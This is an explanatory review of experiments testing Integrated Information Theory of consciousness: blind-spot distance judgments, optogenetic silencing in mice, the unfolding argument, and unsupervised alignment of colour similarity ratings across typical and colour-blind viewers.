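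Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, plan three tasks with 32 participants each, at laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto. Participants compare the distances between pairs of dots, match the sizes of circles, and judge which way a moving dot's path curves. The stimuli surround the blind spot or lie beside it without touching it, and coloured glasses let the researchers show them to one eye at a time. Eye trackers stop a trial if the gaze wanders. The theories' supporters registered these predictions for the eye whose blind spot is involved:

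| Theory | Distances across the blind spot | Consistency of the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Look shorter | Lower |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Unchanged or slightly shorter | Unchanged or slightly lower |
| Active inference | Unchanged | Lower |

IIT's prediction about distance follows from the smaller amount of visual cortex devoted to this region. The prediction about consistency comes from general considerations about perception, not from IIT.

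None of the theories specifies how large the distortion should be, so a small contraction would fit both IIT and neurorepresentationalism. If there is no contraction, IIT is the only one of the three whose prediction about distance fails. The experiment can therefore count against IIT more easily than it can support it. Experiments by Tripathy and colleagues in the 1990s are not encouraging for IIT either. They found little or no distortion across the blind spot, though they tested for the much larger contraction that would result if the brain simply joined the edges together.

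It is also unclear how well the blind spot represents a gap in a grid. The neurons in that patch of V1 still work, because the other eye can activate them, and under IIT working neurons count even when they are silent, so a patch of dead cortex would be a clearer case. For the same reason, IIT's supporters also predict, with low confidence, a contraction when the dots are shown to the other eye.

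When the protocol appeared in January 2026, data collection was under way and there were no results. In August 2026, Grasso and colleagues still listed the prediction as under test.

### Do silent neurons contribute?

Some experienced meditators report "pure presence", a vivid, spacious awareness without objects or thoughts. Grasso and colleagues suggest that IIT's reasoning about silent neurons may apply to this state, since a grid of quiet but working neurons should still specify an extended space. In the preprint *Neural correlates of pure presence* (2024), Boly and colleagues recorded brain waves from long-term practitioners of two Buddhist traditions. Fast (gamma) activity, which usually accompanies the firing of neurons, was lower during pure presence than when their minds wandered.

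The result fits IIT's account of the dark sky but is only weak evidence for that account. Scalp electrodes can show that activity is lower but not that particular neurons are silent, and the remaining activity might be enough to produce the experience. Nobody compared quiet neurons with disabled ones, a comparison for which the theories predict different results.

*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes an INTREPID experiment, designed for mice, that does make this comparison. A mouse sees two striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side, and licks a left or right spout to show which side their midpoint is on. On some trials, the researchers shine light on the left V1, whose neurons carry a gene that lets light stop them from firing. They aim the light only at the parts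 of V1 that do not respond to the patches, leaving a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around the parts that do.

IIT predicts that the mouse will lose the right half of its visual space, even though the neurons that respond to the right-hand patch still work. The mouse should then treat the left half as the whole field and lick the wrong spout for some arrangements of the patches. Neurorepresentationalism predicts this loss only if the disabled neurons were firing enough to affect other areas. Active inference predicts no such loss, though the mouse's speed or accuracy might change.

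The researchers therefore need several levels of background activity, which they produce by changing the screen behind the patches. In pilot recordings from two mice, activity in V1 was not significantly above zero with a grey screen. With a black screen there was some activity, but shutting it off had no significant effect on a frontal area that V1 projects to. Shutting off V1 activity did have a significant effect on that area when the screen showed static noise. The pilot data came from only five sessions, so the grey-screen result is weak evidence that the neurons were silent.

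For each level, the researchers plan to collect sessions until the evidence clearly favours one answer, which should take about 11 or 12 sessions, or until they reach 21. They assume that normal performance is about 70% correct and that a loss of space would lower it to below 30%. Data collection was at an early stage in February 2025, and the paper reports no results from the main experiment.

Interpreting the outcome poses a deeper problem. If the disabled neurons would have stayed silent anyway, every other neuron in the mouse, including those that drive the tongue, receives the same signals as it would have without the light. The mouse should then lick the same spout as before, whatever it experiences. If its licking changes, the most likely explanation is that some of the disabled neurons would have fired during the trial, or that the light disturbed other cells. A supporter of an activity-based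 theory could accept either explanation.

A change in licking would therefore not clearly support IIT. If nothing changed, IIT's registered prediction would have failed. Its supporters could say that the mouse's experience shrank without affecting its behaviour, but it is hard to see how any experiment on mice could show this.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues turned this difficulty into a general argument against IIT, which they called the unfolding argument. "Unfolding" here means replacing a network that has feedback with a one-way network that does the same thing, not working out a Φ-structure.

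The grid that follows a bright dot in *Of maps and grids* has seven units in its middle layer. It can be unfolded over 50 time steps by making 50 copies of those units and sending every signal that would have returned to the layer on to the next copy instead. The resulting 350 units respond to any sequence of inputs just as the original would for 50 steps. But no signal returns to an earlier copy, so according to IIT, the whole network has a φ_s of zero.

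The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists judge what a system experiences from its behaviour, including its reports.
2. Any network with feedback has a one-way counterpart with the same behaviour.
3. According to IIT, the one-way counterpart is not conscious as a whole, even if the original is.
4. If behaviour is good evidence of experience, the counterpart is evidence that IIT is false.
5. If it isn't, no experiment can test what IIT says about either network.

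Supporters of IIT accept the third step, but they have several ways to resist the conclusion.

One objection challenges the equivalence between a brain and its unfolded version, which holds only for a fixed period. An unfolded brain that stayed equivalent for even an hour would be absurdly large, so nobody will meet one, but the argument requires only that such a system be possible.

A better reply is that reports are stronger evidence in some systems than in others. People have reason to trust human reports because each person can compare what they say with what they experience, and other people's brains are much like their own. These reasons don't apply to a machine built to copy someone's answers. This difference supports the proposal to test IIT on humans first, and it makes the unfolded network a strange consequence of the theory rather than a counterexample.

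This reply answers the claim that IIT is already false, but the evidence is still thin. If a functionalist theory fit the human data equally well, scientists would have to decide what the unfolded network experiences by using simplicity and the other criteria for a good explanation.

A third reply is that the argument would also count against many of IIT's rivals. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) extends it to any theory that predicts experiences from what happens inside a system, while researchers infer them from reports. If the internal workings and the reports can vary independently, someone can swap in a system that works differently inside but gives the same reports, and the theory's prediction will then conflict with the inference. If they always vary together, nothing could refute the theory. Sharing this problem with rivals doesn't solve it, and it is particularly awkward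 for IIT, whose supporters emphasise that experience can change while behaviour stays the same.

The argument leaves experiments like Song and colleagues' untouched, because the participants' judgments did change.

### Has anyone tested the Φ-structure itself?

*Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* is the closest attempt. It used electrodes placed directly on patients' brains and compared what the patients saw with patterns of integrated information among groups of electrodes. In some trials, a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye hid an image shown to the other, so the researchers could separate what was on the screen from what the patient consciously saw. The study found that patterns of integrated information matched what the patients consciously saw better than two simpler measures, mutual information and entropy.

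This experiment bears on structure more directly than the dot experiment, because the researchers compared whole patterns rather than a single distance or total. But they estimated the patterns from recorded activity, whereas IIT requires intervention, and they used a measure developed before IIT included relations. A match between patterns and percepts would also support theories in which the patterns merely accompany experience. The experiment also didn't address why space feels extended, since it concerned only which images people saw.

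The largest test of IIT so far provides even less evidence about structure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images shown for different lengths of time. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas in the posterior cortex would stay synchronised while an image was visible. The consortium's preprint, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2023), reports no such sustained synchronisation and concludes that this contradicts the claim that network connectivity specifies consciousness.

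That conclusion is too strong. Two areas can be connected without being synchronised, and they can be synchronised because a third area drives both. The result does count against IIT, since its supporters agreed to the prediction beforehand. But neither this result nor the predictions that the data confirmed show whether a grid's distinctions include, connect and fuse as spots do.

There is some evidence that felt distance depends on connectivity, if the dot training worked as intended, but none yet that it depends on the Φ-structure in particular. To test the structure, researchers would need a model of a patch of V1 that let them calculate, before the experiment, how much each distance should shrink when one connection gets stronger. They would also need a prediction from a rival model with the same connections, in which distance depended only on the neurons' activity. If the two models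 predicted different patterns of contraction, researchers could use people's ordinary judgments about dots to decide between them.

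## Can similarity judgments reveal the structure of an experience?

People can judge how alike two experiences are, such as seeing red and seeing orange, even when they cannot describe either one. The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues base a research programme, the qualia structure paradigm, on these judgments. They ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of experiences and treat the table of ratings as a structure, which they can compare across people, senses and brains.

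The programme has close ties to IIT. Tsuchiya wrote the 2017 paper on the richness of visual experience with Haun, Tononi and Koch. Masafumi Oizumi, a senior author of the programme's main colour study, was the first author of the paper that introduced IIT 3.0.

### Describing red by everything else

In a project description from Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2021), the researchers object to experiments that sort conscious perception into two categories, such as seen and unseen. They propose describing red through its relationships with all other qualia instead of describing red itself.

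They take this idea from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the arrows between them. An arrow can represent a function, or the fact that one number is smaller than another. According to the Yoneda lemma, an object's arrows to or from everything in its category determine the object, apart from differences that don't affect its arrows. In a lecture in Padua, Tsuchiya (2025) summed this up by saying that two things with the same relations are the same.

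A simple version of the reasoning works for distances. Suppose that colours A and B have the same distance to every colour in a table, including A. The distance from A to A is zero, so the distance from B to A is also zero, and A and B cannot be told apart using the table.

Applying the lemma to experience requires an object's relations to everything in the category, but a table of colours gives red's relations only to other colours. The relations must also combine. If red is at distance 1 from purple and purple is at distance 1 from blue, red can be at most 2 from blue, yet a person could rate red and blue as 6 apart. Closer to Truth's *Tsuchiya's relational approach to consciousness* lists a 2022 paper in which Tsuchiya, Steven Phillips and Hayato Saigo model similarity judgments as an "enriched" category, where degrees of similarity can take the place of arrows.

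Using a table also assumes that each pair has one stable rating. Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025) suggest that this may be false, and propose a model of qualia based on the mathematics of quantum theory. Order effects, where the answer to a question depends on which question came before it, would be some evidence for the model. If these effects were large, a single table could not represent the experiences properly.

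The lemma compares A and B by their relations to the same third objects, which also limits its use for comparing people. Two people have no shared third objects, because nobody knows in advance whether one person's blue is the same as the other's. Comparing them therefore requires matching their whole tables of similarity judgments.

### Matching two tables without labels

The usual method compares tables of similarity judgments colour by colour, which assumes that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to another's. Unsupervised alignment doesn't need this assumption because it uses only the distances within each table.

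In this invented example, Ann rates red and orange as 2 apart, red and blue as 5 apart, and orange and blue as 6 apart. Ben rates the same colours, but they appear in his table only as p, q and r. He rates p and r as 2 apart, q and r as 5 apart, and p and q as 6 apart.

The method used in most of these studies is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the match with the smallest mismatch in distances:

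$$\text{mismatch} = \min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left(D_{ij} - D'_{kl}\right)^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is Ann's distance between colours $i$ and $j$, $D'_{kl}$ is Ben's distance between $k$ and $l$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight that a match gives to pairing $i$ with $k$. If each of the three colours has exactly one partner, each pairing has a weight of ⅓. There are six such matches, including these three:

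| Red | Orange | Blue | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | p | q | 0 |
| p | r | q | 0.44 |
| q | p | r | 7.11 |

Only the first match fits perfectly, so Ben's r must correspond to Ann's red. The method succeeds because the three distances are all different.

This method can fail when the colours are arranged symmetrically. Suppose both people have identical tables, which place red, yellow, green and blue at the corners of a square, with neighbours 4 apart and opposite colours 6 apart. Of the 24 possible matches, eight preserve every distance. One moves every colour on by one corner, and another swaps red with green while leaving yellow and blue alone. If the computer picked one of the eight at random, it would pair each colour with itself 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

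Small irregularities solve the problem. If yellow and green are 3 apart instead of 4, two perfect matches remain, the correct one and one that swaps yellow with green and red with blue. If, in addition, green and blue are 5 apart, only the correct match is left. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* treats possible colour experiences as a space with a group of symmetries, the rearrangements that leave its structure unchanged. Alignment can identify a colour only if none of these rearrangements moves it.

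With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matches, far too many to test. The computer instead starts from many guesses, improves each step by step, and keeps the result with the smallest mismatch. This can miss the best match, because the step-by-step improvement can stop at a worse one.

### Typical and colour-blind viewers

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied this method to online ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind. The team checked those reports with an online version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for numbers hidden among coloured dots. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had trouble with red and green.

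The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, but no participant rated more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled ratings from groups of 128 people. They represented each colour as a point in a 20-dimensional space, chose the positions that best explained a group's ratings, and measured the distances between the points. Distances in such a space are always the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, so the method assumes these properties of the ratings rather than testing them.

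The researchers then compared 20 random pairs of groups of each kind. They restored the colour labels only to check the finished matches. The correlations in the table come from one example of each comparison, and the percentages are averages over all 20.

| Groups compared | Correlation of distances | Best match is the same colour | Same colour among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
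| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Two groups with typical vision thus have structures similar enough for a computer to match most colours correctly or nearly so. This also shows that their colour structure is lopsided, since a symmetrical one would have produced shifted or mirrored matches. Alignment with the colour-blind groups almost completely fails, despite a correlation of 0.66. Kawakita and colleagues attribute this failure to local differences, chiefly that reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups.

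They consider a successful match necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They also conjecture that if two structures don't map exactly onto each other, the experiences must differ. The conjecture is hard to apply to real data, because even two typical groups matched only half their colours exactly, and people may use the rating scale differently without seeing the colours differently.

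Despite the paper's title, the study doesn't compare one person's red with another's. A few unusual people in a group of 128 would barely change the group's table. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take at least 4,000 ratings from each person, and they plan to collect them. At five seconds per rating, 4,000 ratings would take each person less than six hours, so the comparison is feasible.

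According to Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), which reports New Scientist's coverage, Tsuchiya has also found people whose colour structure falls between those of the usual groups. These people could make it possible to connect structures that don't align directly.

### Experience or knowledge about colour?

Participants might rate red and pink as similar because they know the colours belong together, rather than because the colours look similar to them. Kawakita and colleagues accept that ratings can reflect such knowledge, and they treat their tables only as approximations to the structure of experience.

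Their own group showed how serious the problem is by finding that large language models can produce colour similarities that align with those of typical viewers. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both matched the human ratings more closely than two standard mathematical models of colour, LAB and RGB, whose matching rates were only 4.3% and 5.4%. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that language models have human qualia. The philosopher Keith Allen also rejects the inference from shared structure to shared experience in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He is criticising a stronger claim than the 2025 paper makes, though it is close to Tsuchiya's summary of the Yoneda lemma.

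A 2025 study by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues compared children's and adults' similarity judgments for nine colours. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that the structures were consistent across ages, although children's use of colour names changes considerably as they grow up. With age, judgments of certain colour combinations became slightly more like adults'. The result makes it less likely that the structure comes mainly from learning colour words, but nine colours give only 36 pairs, too few to reveal fine detail.

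How much language can reproduce also depends on what is being described. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same alignment method to compare how people judged materials by eye with how they described them in words. The two structures matched for broad categories but not for individual items. Infobae reports that people with alexithymia, who struggle to put feelings into words, could still distinguish shades of feeling when watching emotional videos. Tsuchiya's lecture lists that study as in preparation, so it is too early to rely on it.

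### Similarity in the brain

If similarity ratings reflect experience, researchers can look for the same pattern of similarities in the brain. Fleming and Shea (2024) review evidence that brain activity is more alike for things people find more alike. For example, activity along the lower surface of the temporal lobe tracks similarities of colour and shape. Infobae attributes a similar finding in visual cortex to Brian Wandell of Stanford University.

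Colours also produce similar brain activity in different people. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*, they could predict the colour someone saw from other people's brain data alone. Bartels cautions in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* that the finding cannot show how it feels to see red.

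In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) applied alignment without labels to existing brain recordings from mice that had viewed 118 natural scenes and people who had viewed 515. They compared two groups at a time, averaging the data from the 16 mice or four people in each group.

| Area, compared with the same area in another group | Correct matches | Guessing |
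|---|---|---|
| Mouse primary visual cortex | 93.6% | 0.85% |
| Mouse higher visual area VISam | 100% | 0.85% |
| Mouse visual thalamus | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| Mouse hippocampus (CA1) | 0.8% | 0.85% |
| Human V1 | 21% | 0.2% |
| Human posterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 0.2% |

In mice, the similarity structure of primary visual cortex matched itself almost perfectly across groups but matched those of other areas in only about 0–3% of cases. Some higher visual areas matched one another more than half the time. The same scenes therefore have quite different similarity structures at different stages of vision, and people's ratings could not fit all of them equally well. Takeda and colleagues leave comparing brain data with behaviour to future work.

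To meet the standard these studies set, IIT's Φ-structures would have to predict the ratings better than activity does, or predict something that activity doesn't.

### Relations between experiences and relations within one

A similarity rating compares two contents, such as red and orange, while a Φ-structure belongs to a single experience. Grasso and colleagues call similarity an "extrinsic" relation because it characterises red in terms of something other than red.

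This difference is easy to miss because IIT uses the word "relation" for overlaps between causes and effects. Suppose someone sees a red patch on the left and an orange patch on the right. The kernels Grasso and colleagues propose for the two hues would come from separate cliques, so they might share no units, yet the patches would still look similar. Their similarity would lie in a resemblance between the kernels' forms, which is not one of the relations that IIT counts in Φ.

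Another invented example shows how little we can infer about internal structure from a similarity table. Suppose each colour consists of a few effects over units a, b, c and d, and the distance between two colours is the number of effects found in only one of them.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Red | a, b, ab | a, b, c |
| Orange | a, b | a, b |
| Blue | d | d |

For both people, red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue are 3 apart, and red and blue are 4 apart. The two tables of distances are identical and have no symmetry, so alignment would match every colour correctly. But Ann's red contains two overlaps, between ab and a and between ab and b, while Ben's red contains none. Under IIT, these would be two different qualities. A distance measure that included overlaps would distinguish them, but three distances still could not fully determine three structures.

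Predicting similarity judgments from Φ-structures works better than inferring the structures from the judgments. Given two Φ-structures and a rule for measuring how much they differ, researchers could calculate how similar the experiences should be, then use people's ratings to check whether the prediction is wrong. They can't yet do this calculation because nobody has unfolded a colour clique.

Researchers also need to choose a rule for comparing structures. They could count shared distinctions, weight them by φ_d, or align the structures by their internal relations without naming the units. Each rule could give a different similarity table, so a good fit would be weak evidence for IIT if they chose the rule after seeing the ratings.

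### What would connect the two programmes?

Grasso and colleagues see similarity data as a complement to their method. They point out that chemists learned about elements from how they react and the light they emit, without inspecting atoms directly. They compare Tsuchiya's proposed "periodic table of qualia" to the real periodic table, which lists the elements but doesn't explain how they combine. This comparison understates the value of a table, because chemists found the pattern of the elements long before anyone understood electron shells, and any later theory of the atom had to account for that pattern.

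*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) gives the ratings a more important role by requiring researchers to validate any unfolded Φ-structure against them. It recommends taste and smell over colour, because people know much less about how tastes and smells relate to one another. This also makes the test fairer, since researchers would have to predict how smells are arranged before knowing the answer, whereas they could keep adjusting a model clique until it produced the familiar arrangement of colours.

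Tsuchiya agrees that the next step is to align qualia structures with causal structures, and he gives IIT as an example of a theory that could supply the causal structures. He is looking for what category theory calls a functor, a mapping that preserves relations. If two people's causal structures correspond, their experiences should correspond in the same way, whichever of the two comparisons researchers make first. His slides show several versions of IIT as rival mappings, including one without the exclusion postulate. He also sets every theory of consciousness the challenge of predicting qualia structures from the brain's activity or connections.

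Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, have begun the formal side of this work by restating IIT's axioms in category theory. In their version, for example, the connection of two spots becomes an intersection and their fusion becomes a union. They want principles that don't depend on a particular set of formulas. They also warn that researchers have to add assumptions because IIT's calculations are intractable, which makes it hard to tell the core of the theory from the rest. If a predicted colour table failed to match the ratings, supporters could blame the approximations rather than the theory.

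The existing comparison between typical and colour-blind viewers cannot replace such a test. Red–green colour blindness usually begins in the light-sensitive cones of the eye, so red and green patches may put a colour-blind viewer's cortex into more similar states. The viewer would then rate the two colours as more similar whether experience depended on activity or on causal structure.

A more informative test would start with a small model clique based on measured connections. Researchers would fix its units, its states and the rule for comparing structures, then unfold the clique's Φ-structure in each state. This is feasible for about ten units, though they would have to assume that the clique belongs to the main complex. The resulting table of similarities between structures would have to match people's similarity ratings without labels pairing states with experiences, and match them better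 than a table based on the same clique's activity.

A change in similarity ratings that followed a change in neural connections would connect the two programmes most directly. Suppose that training or stimulation altered a clique so that, according to its Φ-structures, two smells should become more alike, while the neurons' responses to each smell stayed the same. If people then rated those smells as more alike, and their ratings of other pairs changed or stayed the same as predicted, similarity judgments would provide evidence about causal structure that a table of the neurons' activity could not.
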